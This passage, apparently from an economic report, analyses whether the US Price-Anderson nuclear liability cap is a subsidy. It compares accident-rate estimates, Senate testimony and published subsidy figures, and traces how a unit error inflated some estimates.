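Later reviews raised the estimated damage and lowered the estimated frequency of accidents. The 2015 review put Fukushima's cost at 12.2 trillion yen and scaled it to about 9.1 trillion for a typical new plant. The charge still fell to 0.3 yen (Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, *発電コスト検証ＷＧ【原子力】*, 2021) because the reviewers spread the cost over 4,000 reactor-years instead of 2,000. They based this on engineering studies of reactors seeking permission to restart, in which new equipment cut the estimated frequency of core damage by a factor of about 2.4. In 2021 the estimated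 cost of the accident was 23.8 trillion yen, scaled to 15.7 trillion, and the charge rose to 0.6 yen.

By 2024 the engineering studies showed much larger gains, with the estimated core damage frequency in ten restarted reactors down to about one seventy-fifth of its earlier value. The Agency for Natural Resources and Energy asked the reviewers whether to recognize this reduction or keep 4,000 reactor-years as a cautious assumption. Applying a factor of 75 to the original 2,000 reactor-years would spread the damage over 150,000 reactor-years and cut the charge from 0.6 yen to below 0.02 yen.

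### Statistical studies of many smaller accidents

Severe accidents are so rare that statisticians have tried to learn from smaller ones. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, depending on whether Fukushima is treated as one event or three. This gives a rate of 2 to 5 per 10,000 reactor-years. The paper argues that data on the few worst accidents are reliable only when combined with data on the much larger number of ordinary ones, including those at other kinds of nuclear facility. Using this approach, it finds that safety analyses understate the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

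The list of core damage events is open to argument. It omits earlier accidents in which some fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980. Adding those two to a count of three would raise the rate by two-thirds. But both accidents did little harm outside the plants, and Fermi 1 was a small experimental reactor, so there is reason to leave them out when estimating losses above a cap.

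Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, built a much larger dataset of 174 accidents since 1946. Their main sample consists of events that cost at least $20 million in 2013 dollars. The number of such events per operating reactor has fallen since the 1970s, but about one a year still happens. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage in the whole dataset.

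From these data they estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, one at least as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years, and one at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. If the yearly chance is constant, an accident at least as costly as Fukushima would happen about once every 72 years on average. With 400 reactors, that is roughly once every 29,000 reactor-years, about one-twentieth of the rate implied by Earth Track's calculation for Japan.

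The American liability cap would leave about $91 billion of Fukushima's $139 billion in offsite costs uncovered, since the limit for an accident at three reactors is $47.8 billion. If such an accident happens once every 29,000 reactor-years, the expected uncovered cost is $3.1 million per reactor-year, or 0.04 cents per kWh. This estimate is low because it treats every larger accident as the size of Fukushima and leaves out smaller ones that would still exceed the cap.

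Wheatley and his colleagues prefer to measure accidents in dollars partly because the official severity scale stops at 7, while Fukushima's cost would put it between 10 and 11. But an accident's cost also depends on what a government decides to pay for. Japan widened its compensation criteria more than a decade after the reactors failed, which raised Fukushima's cost. The study's forecasts may also be too high if the accident rate has fallen because reactors improved, and if large losses come mostly from old reactors. There have been too few large losses to tell whether catastrophes have become rarer as fast as ordinary accidents have.

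### How little a few accidents reveal

Even if everyone agreed on which accidents count, the true accident rate could differ widely from the observed one. If accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. If three accidents are observed, the 95 percent range for the long-run average per period is then 0.62 to 8.8, a factor of 14. An average of 0.62 would produce three or more accidents only one time in 40, and an average of 8.8 would produce three or fewer equally rarely.

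The range is wider for accidents with very large offsite costs because there have been only two, Chernobyl and Fukushima. In the next table, every such accident costs as much as Fukushima and the American cap for three reactors applies. The last column gives the subsidy for a reactor generating 8 billion kWh a year.

| Record | Very costly accidents | Reactor-years | 95 percent range for the rate | Subsidy, cents per kWh |
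|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2 | 14,300 | 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 0.02 to 0.6 |
| Japan | 1 | 1,500 | 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 270 | 0.02 to 4.2 |
| United States | 0 | about 3,800 | 0 to 1 in 1,000 | 0 to 1.1 |

At the observed world rate of one in 7,150, the subsidy is 0.16 cents. The three ranges overlap, so the records of Japan and the United States are both consistent with a subsidy of a tenth of a cent, even though simple division gives 2.1 cents for Japan and practically nothing for the United States.

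These ranges reflect only chance variation in the number of accidents. They assume that all reactors are equally risky, although Chernobyl's release was larger partly because of its design, which lacked the kind of containment building used in the United States. If Chernobyl is excluded as irrelevant to American reactors, the observed rate is one in 14,300 and the subsidy is 0.08 cents. The size of the loss is also uncertain. With the center's higher estimates for Fukushima, the uncovered amount would be several times as large.

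The observed rate of core damage is quite close to engineering estimates. Worldwide, there was one event per 4,800 reactor-years or so up to Fukushima. Engineering studies of eleven Japanese reactors, as they were before the new safety equipment was added, gave an average of one per 5,200. However, engineers did those studies after Fukushima and may have taken it into account.

The two approaches differ more on how often a core melt causes a major release. The French estimates assumed 19 percent, but two of the three core melts in the world record caused one, or one of two if Chernobyl is excluded. These samples are too small to show that 19 percent is wrong, but whether a melt causes a major release determines whether losses exceed a cap.

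Operating experience will not soon show whether the upgraded reactors are as safe as estimated in their studies. If the frequency of core melts falls by a factor of 75 from one in 5,200 reactor-years, the new frequency is about one in 390,000. Even if a world fleet of 400 such reactors ran for 50 years without a melt, that would establish with 95 percent confidence only that melts happen less often than about once in 6,700 reactor-years.

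## The dispute over whether the cap is a subsidy at all

In January 2002 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on renewing the Price-Anderson Act, which was due to expire that August. The cap was then about $9.5 billion. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, testified that the act was not a federal subsidy because the price of electricity already included the cost of the coverage. John Quattrocchi of American Nuclear Insurers agreed. Peter Bradford, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, testified that the industry's duty to pay up to $9 billion was not a subsidy but that the limit on liability above that amount was. Their testimony is in the hearing record, *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization* (2003), from the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works.

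### Money paid and protection given

Fertel defined a subsidy as a grant of government money to a private enterprise, and by that definition the cap was not a subsidy. Insurers and the industry had paid every claim against a commercial reactor, and operators had paid the Treasury about $21 million in fees for the early federal guarantee. He added that no other energy industry had to arrange billions of dollars of coverage, and that the public bears the risk of floods from failed hydroelectric dams.

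A definition of subsidy that counts only payments leaves out anything of value a government gives without spending money. A free loan guarantee, for example, lowers a company's interest payments from the first day, even if the company never defaults. The comparison with dams suggests that hydropower may receive a similar benefit, but that doesn't cancel the benefit to reactors.

Fertel's point about prices also applies only to the cover below the cap. As Anthony Heyes replied in *Regulation*, electricity prices do not include the accident risk above it. He quoted the 1992 federal energy study, which reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded in 1983 that the limits were significant enough to be a subsidy. Some critics of the act have overstated the subsidy. *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, first said that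 the act made it unnecessary for operators to buy insurance. Its author changed this to "adequate insurance" after a reader objected.

The economist Benjamin Zycher had made a narrower argument in a 1992 letter to Regulation. In Heyes's account, Zycher distinguished an expected subsidy from an actual one, which would exist only after an accident led to payments beyond the limit. Heyes called this fuzzy thinking. If the government offered to pay for his car insurance, he wrote, he would be better off whether or not he crashed.

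Over a long enough period, the two ways of counting give the same total. In the earlier example of a $100 billion accident and a $16 billion cap, the expected subsidy to the fleet adds up to $84 billion over the roughly 1,060 years between accidents, which is the loss that one accident leaves uncovered. Zycher's method counts the whole sum in the year of the accident and nothing in the other years. But a company must decide whether to build a reactor without knowing when an accident will happen, so only the expected value can affect its decision.

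Zycher later called the subsidy label "simply incorrect" for a different reason, in an article for The Hill, *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (2016). He argued that people can also reduce the damage from an accident by living away from reactors, and that a liability limit gives them a reason to do so. If they could count on full compensation, he reasoned, too many people and businesses would settle nearby, just as generous disaster grants encourage building in hurricane zones.

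Under this argument, the transfer may be useful, but the limit still moves part of the cost onto the neighbors. The incentive is also very weak. If a million residents shared the uncovered $84 billion equally, each would have an expected uncovered loss of 84 cents a year, too little to affect where anyone lives. Zycher concedes that the limit would serve no purpose if the government compensated the victims anyway, and Congress has promised to consider doing so.

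### Operators that could not pay the full loss

Heyes's comparison fits a driver who would otherwise buy insurance. A driver who owns nothing might not buy it, and neither might a company with too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Quattrocchi told the senators that liability is always limited to the assets of the company at fault.

Rothwell (2002), in *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?*, concluded that "there has been no direct subsidy of the nuclear power industry" through the act, although he had co-written the 1990 estimate of its implicit value. According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, he reasoned that companies in hazardous businesses buy what insurance they can and go bankrupt if damages exceed their value. Many nuclear operators were worth less than the cap, so victims would receive more under the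 act than from an operator with unlimited liability.

Quattrocchi cited the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, as an example. Union Carbide had no liability cap and settled for $470 million, about $1,000 for each person killed or injured. Harry Reid, the subcommittee's chairman, replied that the company would have had to pay more in an American court.

To allow for limited assets, let A be everything that victims could collect from the operator if there were no cap, including its insurance. Without a cap the operator pays the smaller of L and A, written min(L, A). The cap is therefore worth

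operator's gain = E[max(min(L, A) − C, 0)]

The public's uncovered loss is still E[max(L − C, 0)]. The table applies both formulas to the same example, in dollars per reactor-year. The last column shows the uncovered loss without the act, and therefore without the shared fund.

| Most that victims could collect without the act (A) | Operator's gain from the cap | Uncovered loss with the act | Uncovered loss without the act |
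|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0 | $840,000 | $900,000 |
| $50 billion | $340,000 | $840,000 | $500,000 |
| $100 billion or more | $840,000 | $840,000 | $0 |

Rothwell is right in the first row, where the cap saves the operator nothing and victims are better off by $60,000 a year because other reactor owners contribute. In the second row, bankruptcy would already free the operator from half of the loss, as it would a company in any other industry, and the cap frees it from another $340,000 a year. The public bears $840,000 a year in every row.

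The amount that counts as the subsidy depends on whom reactor operators are compared with. Compared with firms in other industries, whose shareholders also have limited liability, they gain the amount in the second column. Compared with an operator that pays for all the harm it causes, they gain the amount in the third column, which the published estimates try to measure.

An owner in the first row may even lose money through the act. After an accident at its own reactor, the act spares it about $9.3 billion, which is worth $93,000 a year. In return, it helps to protect the other owners, at the expected cost of $156,000 a year calculated earlier. The difference of about $63,000 goes to victims. (It is slightly more than the $60,000 above because the actual limit is $16.3 billion.)

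Rothwell's conclusion holds if the alternative is no act at all, which would remove the shared fund along with the cap. Bradford instead proposed to the senators that the cap be removed and the fund kept, with owners paying yearly premiums until they had covered all the damage. At the present maximum of about $2.3 billion a year, paying for a $100 billion accident would take more than 42 years. With 5 percent interest, those payments would be worth about $41 billion on the day of the accident. Compared with this arrangement, even a company with few assets gains from the cap, because the cap limits what it owes for other companies' accidents.

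Quattrocchi doubted that mutual insurance could be separated from the liability limit. He compared the act to a three-legged stool that would fall over without the limit, because few utilities in New York would accept unlimited responsibility for an accident in California. In *Renewal of the Price Anderson Act* (2002), his written testimony to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, Bradford replied that marine oil shippers must take part in mutual insurance whatever their liability limit. Congress could make an unlimited fund a condition of a reactor license, but some companies might then decide not to build.

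### Companies with one reactor

Some reactor owners have few assets. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found that 11 limited liability companies held the licenses for 31 of the 103 operating plants. The owners of such a company are not personally liable for its debts. One of the 11, Exelon Generation, was very large and held or shared the licenses for 16 plants, but the companies that owned Vermont Yankee and Seabrook had one reactor each.

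For a company like that, A is smallest when L is large. Fertel put the yearly revenue of a 1,000-megawatt plant at about $300 million. A severe accident would end that income and make the plant worthless, so victims could collect little more than the primary insurance, which is far below the cap. The operator's gain under the formula is then zero, even though the uncovered loss is as large as it would be if a rich utility owned the plant.

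Insurers have dealt with part of this problem. According to GAO, American Nuclear Insurers required a letter from a parent or affiliated company promising to pay the retrospective premiums, which were at most $95.8 million per plant in 2004, if the subsidiary could not. The promise covers nothing above the cap. In *Financial Insecurity*, a report for the campaign groups Riverkeeper and the STAR Foundation, Schlissel, Peterson and Biewald (2002) warned that a parent could let such a subsidiary go bankrupt and keep its other businesses, and recommended that parents be fully responsible for a subsidiary's unmet liabilities. The NRC (2004) told GAO that it knew of no problems caused by this form of ownership.

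Removing the cap would change little for a one-reactor company unless Congress also made its parent company liable. It would also give large utilities a reason to put each reactor into a separate company, which would reduce the operator's gain from the cap without reducing the public's uncovered loss.

### The legal defenses operators gave up

Under the act, operators and their insurers give up most of their legal defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a release with severe consequences offsite. As Quattrocchi explained to the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, they can no longer argue that they were not at fault or that the victim was careless. They also cannot argue that a claim came too late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the harm. The act also covers the cost of precautionary evacuations. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid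 $1.3 million to about 3,100 families without asking them to give up any claims.

Victims must still prove that the release caused their injury. About 2,200 people sued over Three Mile Island after the first settlements, and a federal court ruled against them because their evidence of a link was too weak.

A net valuation of the cap would subtract what these concessions cost the operator. Let q be the chance that victims would win if the operator kept its defenses. If A is larger than the cap, then

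net gain = E[max(min(L, A) − C, 0)] − (1 − q) × E[min(L, A)]

Suppose the example also includes a second kind of accident, which costs $5 billion and happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, and that victims could collect up to $50 billion. The smaller accident never reaches the cap, so the first term is still $340,000. But the operator's expected payments without a cap rise to $1 million a year, half from each kind of accident.

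| Chance that victims would win anyway (q) | Value of the cap | Cost of giving up defenses | Net gain to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | $340,000 | $20,000 | $320,000 |
| 80% | $340,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 |
| 60% | $340,000 | $400,000 | −$60,000 |

The first row is probably the most realistic for a catastrophe. Many American states already hold anyone who carries on abnormally dangerous activities liable without proof of fault, so an operator would have few good defenses after a large release. Its agreement to give up those defenses may be worth more to victims as a saving in time and legal costs. Victims would still pay for part of that saving because, according to Quattrocchi's testimony, the cost of defending claims counts toward the limit.

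The deduction also makes sense only if Congress would not have required the waiver without the cap. Bradford saw no necessary connection between the limit and the act's more useful features. He told the senators that the original bargain had also given the public rights to take part in reactor licensing, and that those rights had since shrunk, usually on the argument that nuclear technology had matured. If it had, he argued, it no longer needed a liability limit.

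### Why the industry defends the cap

Heyes argued in *Regulation* that the industry's lobbyists would not spend so much time, money and political capital on renewing the cap if it were worth little, so they must think the subsidy is large. Vice President Dick Cheney had said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without the cap.

A benefit can be tiny per kilowatt-hour and still be worth lobbying for. The 2002 renewal mattered only for new reactors, and the Nuclear Energy Institute hoped to add 50,000 megawatts of capacity in 20 years. With 50 new reactors, each receiving an annual subsidy of $840,000, the cap would be worth $42 million a year, easily enough to pay for a lobbying campaign.

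The institute also lobbied over smaller sums. In the same testimony, Fertel asked Congress to count a group of small reactors, up to 1,300 megawatts in total, as one reactor for the retrospective premium. This would have cut the bill for ten 130-megawatt units after an accident from $881 million to $88 million. If each of the 106 reactors then in the pool had a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a severe accident, the saving would have averaged about $0.8 million a year.

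By contrast, Horst's corrected estimate of about $3,000 per reactor-year would give 50 new reactors only $150,000 a year in total. The industry's behavior is some evidence against estimates that low, unless companies value the cap for reasons other than the expected loss.

The industry's support for renewal is weaker evidence of a subsidy than it looks, because the industry was mostly defending the whole act. According to Bradford's written testimony, most of the witnesses who supported renewal in the House in 2001 said little or nothing about the limit. He counted two who endorsed it, Quattrocchi and a representative of the reactor supplier Westinghouse. The cap also protects suppliers, which may have far more to lose than a company with one reactor. The industry's total gain is therefore larger than a formula based only on the operator's assets would show. Quattrocchi added that without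 a limit, suppliers would seek their own insurance, and insurers could face too many claims from a single accident.

Bradford argued that the cap mainly affects the cost of capital, because investors accept a lower return when they bear less risk. If investors in a $6 billion plant demanded an extra 0.1 percentage point a year without the cap (an invented figure), that would cost $6 million a year, about seven times the fair premium of $840,000. But investors in a one-reactor company lose nearly everything in a severe accident with or without a cap, so the cap should hardly change the return they demand. The effect should be larger for a company with other businesses to lose. Even so, a one-in-100,000 annual chance of losing $50 billion of other assets is an expected loss of only $500,000 a year. To demand $6 million, investors would have to think an accident 12 times as likely or be very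 averse to the risk.

A risk load could also make the subsidy several times the expected loss, but this assumes that someone would sell the cover.

Insurers may instead refuse to take on a risk they can't estimate. Quattrocchi told the senators that nuclear accidents lack "credible predictability." After the attacks of September 11, 2001, his pool raised premiums by 30 percent and limited its terrorism cover to $200 million in total for the whole industry. A company that cannot buy more cover at any price may decide not to build, even if the expected loss is small. Supporters of the 2024 extension similarly said that the limit gives insurers and investors certainty, according to a news report quoted by the free-market blog MasterResource.

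This last explanation seems the most convincing because it is consistent with both a low expected loss and a determined defense of the cap. It also means that we can infer little from lobbying about what accidents are likely to cost the public.

### The effect on safety

Economic theory predicts that a cap makes operators less careful, because they bear less of the damage. Heyes thought this logic was difficult to dispute but found little or no hard evidence of how large the effect is. Ralph Winter, the economist who testified in the Canadian case, was sure the cap raised the risk of an accident. He could not say whether the increase was 13 percent or 35 percent, and he did not believe anyone could give a precise figure.

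A hypothetical example shows how the effect depends on the owner's wealth. Suppose an upgrade would halve the frequency of the $100 billion accident, from one in 100,000 reactor-years to one in 200,000. The accident would destroy the plant, which is worth $5 billion. The table shows what the upgrade would save each year on average.

| Who saves | Average yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $525,000 |
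| Owner with the cap | $26,000 |
| Owner without the cap, with $10 billion of other assets | $75,000 |
| Owner without the cap, with at least $100 billion of other assets | $525,000 |

If the upgrade costs $100,000 a year, it is well worth buying for society, but only the richest owner would buy it, and only without a cap. Removing the cap would make almost no difference for an owner with no other assets, who could not pay anyway. The cap therefore weakens safety incentives most for the companies that gain most from it.

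Fertel rejected the idea that the act discourages safety. He told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that an owner invests in a plant to earn a return, and that a plant earns nothing if it has an accident or regulators shut it down. This gives owners a good reason to prevent core damage, which destroys the plant whether or not much radioactive material escapes. They have much less reason to spend money on reducing the damage outside the plant once an accident has begun, because they have already lost the plant by then.

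Bradford's examples were of this second kind. He argued that the cap removes market incentives for remote sites, underground construction and reactors that cannot cause a catastrophe, and called it "less a subsidy of nuclear power than of nuclear catastrophe." A reactor that could never do more damage than the cap would gain nothing from it but would compete with reactors that do. At $840,000 a year, this disadvantage is about 0.01 cents per kWh, less than 0.2 percent of the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 cost estimate for a new reactor. That is too small to decide which design a utility buys, unless catastrophes are much more likely or more costly than in the example or investors charge heavily for the risk.

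Regulation can replace some of the missing incentive, since an operator must meet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety rules whatever it would owe after an accident. Heyes accepted this but doubted that regulators could be relied on to do it well. AIER, a free-market research institute, wants Congress to repeal the act and leave both safety and insurance regulation to private firms (AIER 2026). Insurers that had to pay the whole loss would have reason to inspect plants and charge more for the riskier ones. But insurers have never offered more than a small fraction of the cost of a catastrophe, so above their limit only the owner's assets would be at stake.

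## Why the published figures differ when put in one unit

Published estimates of the cap's value use different currencies, price years and amounts of electricity per reactor. The table converts the main ones to US dollars and cents. "Whole loss" marks studies that counted all the damage from an accident without deducting a cap.

| Estimate | Cap | Method | $ million per reactor-year | Billion kWh per reactor-year | US cents per kWh | Risk load |
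|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1975, GAO | $560 million | Cost of extra insurance | 0.32–0.40 | 8 | 0.004–0.005 | As in premiums |
| US, 1990, Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | Premium and curve | 60 | 8 | 0.75 | No |
| US, 1990, Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | Premium and curve | 22 | 8 | 0.28 | No |
| US, 1992, Energy Information Administration | $7 billion | 1990 figure plus inflation | 28 | 8 | 0.35 | No |
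| US, 1998, Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | Contract corrected | 13.3 | 8 | 0.17 | No |
| US, 1998, Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | Contract corrected | 2.3 | 8 | 0.03 | No |
| US, 2002, Heyes | $9.5 billion | Personal judgment | 40–2,400 | 8 | 0.5–30 | Not stated |
| US, 2006, Horst, $10 billion worst case | $7.15 billion | Curve corrected | 0.003 | 8 | 0.00004 | No |
| US, 2006, Horst, $500 billion worst case | $7.15 billion | Curve corrected | 0.96–3.2 | 8 | 0.01–0.04 | No |
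| US, 2008, Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | Risk studies | 0.6 | 8 | 0.0075 | No |
| US, 2011, Koplow | $12.7 billion | Range drawn from other studies | 8–200 | 8 | 0.1–2.5 | Not stated |
| US cap, 2015 accident rate from Wheatley and colleagues | About $16 billion for one reactor, $47.8 billion for three failing together as at Fukushima | Past accidents | 3.1 | 8 | 0.04 | No |
| Canada, 2000, Heyes and Heyes | C$75 million | Premium and curve | 0.5–150 | 5.8 | 0.01–2.6 | 30 percent for overheads and profit |
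| France, 2009, Faure and Fiore | €91 million | Premium and curve | 0.2–4.6 | 7 | 0.003–0.07 | No |
| Switzerland, 2004, Schneider and Zweifel | CHF 0.7 billion, raised to 4 billion | Survey of residents | 32 | 8 | 0.40 | Residents' own aversion |
| Germany, 2011, Günther and colleagues | €2.5 billion of security, no legal cap | Savings fund | 1,600–773,000 | 8.3 | 19–9,400 | Not a premium |
| Japan, 2011, Earth Track | Whole loss | Fukushima's cost over past output | 17–164 | 4.4 | 0.39–3.7 | No |
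| Japan, 2011, government cost committee | Whole loss | One disaster in 2,000 reactor-years | 35 | 5.6 | 0.6 | No |

The American rows use the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 91 percent of the time. The Canadian, French and German rows use the outputs those studies stated or implied. The output for Earth Track's estimate is 6,650 billion kWh divided by Japan's 1,500 reactor-years, and the output for the Japanese committee's is 280 billion kWh a year divided among 50 reactors. Schneider and Zweifel published their estimate only in cents, so it was converted to dollars using an assumed output of 8 billion kWh. The exchange rates are yearly averages: 73 US cents to the Canadian dollar in 1995, $1.39 to the euro in 2009 and 2011, and 80 yen to the dollar in 2011.

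The amounts are in the prices each study used, except for the GAO figures, which the Safe Energy Communication Council restated in 2001 dollars. American consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million would be about $65 million today.

The estimates run from 0.00004 cents to 9,400 cents per kWh, but a few rows account for most of that range. The German figures are payments into a savings fund. The lowest figure assumes that no accident can cause more than $10 billion in damage. The 1990, 1992 and 1998 American estimates and the Canadian one contain the errors described earlier.

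Without those rows, the estimates of expected loss above a cap are much closer together. GAO, Horst's $500 billion case, the Congressional Budget Office, the French study and the calculation from Wheatley's accident rate all fall between 0.003 and 0.07 cents. CE Delft's estimate for Dutch plants is similar, at a few hundredths of a cent. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of these studies took the chance of a severe accident from regulators or engineering studies. The two Japanese estimates, which start from Fukushima, are at least five times the top of that range. The Congressional Budget Office's figure would fall to 0.0002 cents if the accident frequency the office printed is right.

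### How 0.03 cents became 2 or 3 cents

Heyes wrote in *Regulation* in 2002 that his and Liston-Heyes's result was equal to "perhaps 2¢ to 3¢ per kilowatt-hour." Their result was $2.3 million per reactor-year, or 0.029 cents per kWh for a reactor generating 8 billion kWh a year, so the figure in the article is about 100 times too high. It also contradicts his statement in the article that his correction cut Dubin and Rothwell's estimate by a factor of about ten. At 2 to 3 cents per kWh, a reactor would receive $160 million to $240 million a year, which is five to seven times the $33 million that Heyes gave for their estimate.

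The article shows no calculation, so any explanation of the error is a guess. A mix-up of dollars and cents could explain it, since reading 0.029 cents as $0.029 gives 2.9 cents. A decimal point may instead have dropped out in printing, since "0.02¢ to 0.03¢" would have been correct, but this seems less likely because the article prints 0.5 cents with its decimal point a few sentences earlier. Heyes may also have been thinking of Canada, where the most pessimistic scenarios in his 2000 article with Liston-Heyes came to between 2 and 4 Canadian cents.

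Heyes's guess of 0.5 to 30 cents seems to contain the same mistake. He thought the true subsidy could be ten times his estimate, and ten times 3 cents is 30 cents. At 30 cents, the 103 reactors of 2002 would have received about $250 billion a year, enough to pay for two or three worst-case accidents every year at his figure of $100 billion each. Even the lower end, 0.5 cents, is higher than both formal estimates he discussed, which convert to 0.03 and 0.4 cents.

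Dividing the range by 100 gives 0.005 to 0.3 cents, or $400,000 to $24 million per reactor-year. That range includes his own estimate and extends to ten times that estimate, which is consistent with the uncertainty he described.

### Koplow's range of 0.1 to 2.5 cents

Koplow (2011) brought the mistake to a wider audience in *Nuclear Power*, a review of American nuclear subsidies written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of nuclear power. Koplow, who founded Earth Track, reported Heyes's range as 0.5 to 2.5 cents. The figure 2.5 does not appear in Heyes's article, although it is the midpoint of 2 and 3. Koplow warned that the values were only indicative and that even Heyes wanted better ones, but he used 0.1 to 2.5 cents in his own totals.

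Both ends of the adopted range are hard to support. The lower end, 0.1 cents, is 13 times the Congressional Budget Office's figure and higher than the highest French one, both of which Koplow cited. He doubted such low values because the industry had fought for the cap for half a century, but he gave no calculation for his own. The upper end equals $200 million per reactor-year. With a $100 billion accident and Koplow's figure of $12.7 billion for cover, the expected uncovered loss would be that large only if each reactor had an accident about every 440 years, or one every four years across the 104 reactors then operating. A heavy risk load could justify some of the gap between the expected loss and $200 million, but Koplow did not calculate one.

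The cap has a large effect on his totals. He estimated all continuing subsidies to existing investor-owned reactors at 0.74 to 4.16 cents per kWh, or 13 to 70 percent of the value of their power. The cap accounts for 2.4 cents of the 3.4-cent difference between the low and high totals. If the upper value for the cap is 0.3 cents, the top of Heyes's range after dividing by 100, the highest total falls to about 2 cents, or a third of the value of the power. For publicly owned reactors, the highest total falls from 98 percent to about 60 percent. The 70 and 98 percent figures therefore both include the error.

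Koplow's argument about new reactors still holds after the correction. His highest subsidy total for an investor-owned reactor falls from 11.4 to 9.2 cents, still well above the 5.7 cents he expected the power to be worth. Most of that total comes from help with construction costs.

### Reviews that leave the cap out

More recent critics of nuclear subsidies have been reluctant to use any of these numbers. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding Nuclear Subsidies* (2021) adds up 20 years of federal support and gives several items to the nearest dollar, including $9.3 billion for research and development. It lists the liability cap and free uranium from federal land as "unquantified" items. Bradley's *Nuclear Power* (2026) calls for repeal of the Price-Anderson Act but gives no dollar figure for the cap in its ten key points.

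The Taxpayers for Common Sense list puts no value on the cap. That avoids estimation errors, but readers cannot tell whether the missing item is large or small. The published values, applied to 94 reactors over 20 years, would add very different amounts to the list.

| Estimate used | Value of the cap over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | $1.1 billion |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, cap after 1988 | $4.3 billion |
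| Dubin and Rothwell, cap after 1988 | $41 billion |
| Koplow | $15 billion to $376 billion |

Under the first estimate, the subsidy from the cap is small compared with research spending, but under the highest it is larger than all the other items on the list combined.

Old estimates also continue to circulate after they are corrected. In 2011, 13 years after the first correction, Zelenika-Zovko and Pearce cited Dubin and Rothwell in an *Energy Policy* article about diverting indirect nuclear subsidies to solar power.

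### Payments that come late or not at all

All the estimates above treat the cap as money that victims would receive in full. Koplow pointed out that most of it would come from retrospective premiums, which owners pay in yearly installments. Under the 2010 rules, for each reactor, an owner owed up to $117.5 million but no more than $17.5 million a year, so paying in full would take seven installments.

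Koplow discounted these payments to the day of the accident at 12 percent, a rate he derived from the planned financing of a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The financing was to be half debt at 12 percent and half equity at 18 percent, an average of 15 percent, and he subtracted 3 percentage points for expected inflation. At that rate, each reactor's seven payments are worth about $77.7 million. With 105 reactors and $375 million of primary insurance, the total cover falls from $12.7 billion to $8.5 billion.

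An extra $4.2 billion of uncovered loss per accident raises the subsidy by $42,000 per reactor-year, or about 0.0005 cents per kWh, if an accident happens once in 100,000 reactor-years. The $4.2 billion increases the uncovered loss by 57 percent for a $20 billion accident, 5 percent for a $100 billion accident and less than 1 percent for a $500 billion accident.

Even this adjustment is probably too large. The 12 percent rate is the return investors demand from a risky project, and victims waiting for compensation might reasonably use a lower one. At 3 percent the cover would be worth $11.4 billion. Koplow also discounted the payments but not the damage, reasoning that many accidents would cause a surge of claims at once. Some costs, such as evacuation, do come at once, but Japan was still widening its compensation criteria more than a decade after Fukushima. If claims arrive as slowly as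 the premiums, victims lose little from the delay.

Default could matter more, because an accident would probably hurt the whole industry, through lost public confidence and new safety rules, just when every owner had to pay. In 2009 Exelon was the only owner of 12 reactors and part owner of seven more, so its bankruptcy could have removed at least 11 percent of the owners' pool. The insurers' pool would cover defaults only in the first year and only for three reactors, which Koplow put at $52.5 million, compared with the $1.8 billion that all owners together would have owed that year. The law also lets the government postpone a financially distressed owner's payments at the government's own low interest rate, which gives a struggling owner a reason to ask for a delay. Earth Track adds that the owners' pool shrinks as reactors close.

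Delay and default together have their largest effect if no owner pays anything. A $100 billion accident today would then leave $99.5 billion uncovered instead of $83.7 billion, raising the subsidy by about 19 percent, or 0.002 cents per kWh. Delay and default are serious for the victims of a moderate accident, but they cannot explain why one study's estimate is 100 times another's.

### The causes ranked by size

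The next table compares the effect of each disagreement. The rows for the risk load and the cap use the example of a $100 billion accident once in 100,000 reactor-years. The worst-case and deaths rows change only the loss and use a $16 billion cap.

| Cause | Lower value | Higher value | Subsidy rises by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe accident | 3 in 100 million (Congressional Budget Office) | 1 in 1,500 (Japan's record) | 22,000 |
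| Factor missing from the loss curve | Horst's refit | Heyes and Liston-Heyes | 400 to 770 |
| Worst-case loss | $40.5 billion (Atomic Energy Commission) | $8.5 trillion (Günther and colleagues) | 350 |
| Unit error | 0.03 cents | 2 to 3 cents | 70 to 100 |
| Risk load of 0.1 percent a year | None | Collateral shared by 94 reactors, or held for one | 2 to 100 |
| Deaths, at $5 million each | Property only | Property and deaths | 2 |
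| Level of the cap | $16 billion | $560 million | 1.2 |

The first factor, accident probability, exaggerates the disagreement about any one kind of accident, because the Congressional Budget Office's frequency is for a $500 billion accident and Japan's is for one that cost $139 billion offsite. In a fairer comparison, probability would still rank first or close to it. The world has had two very costly accidents, and that record alone is consistent with rates that differ by a factor of 30, so the estimates of analysts who agreed on everything else could still differ by that much.

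The assumed worst-case loss ranks high among the reasons the figures differ, mainly because of the German study. Most recent estimates assume a loss between $100 billion and $500 billion, and going from the lower figure to the higher multiplies the subsidy by about six. Since the probability of an accident is multiplied by the loss, an analyst who is pessimistic about both can easily get an estimate 100 times an optimist's without making any mistake.

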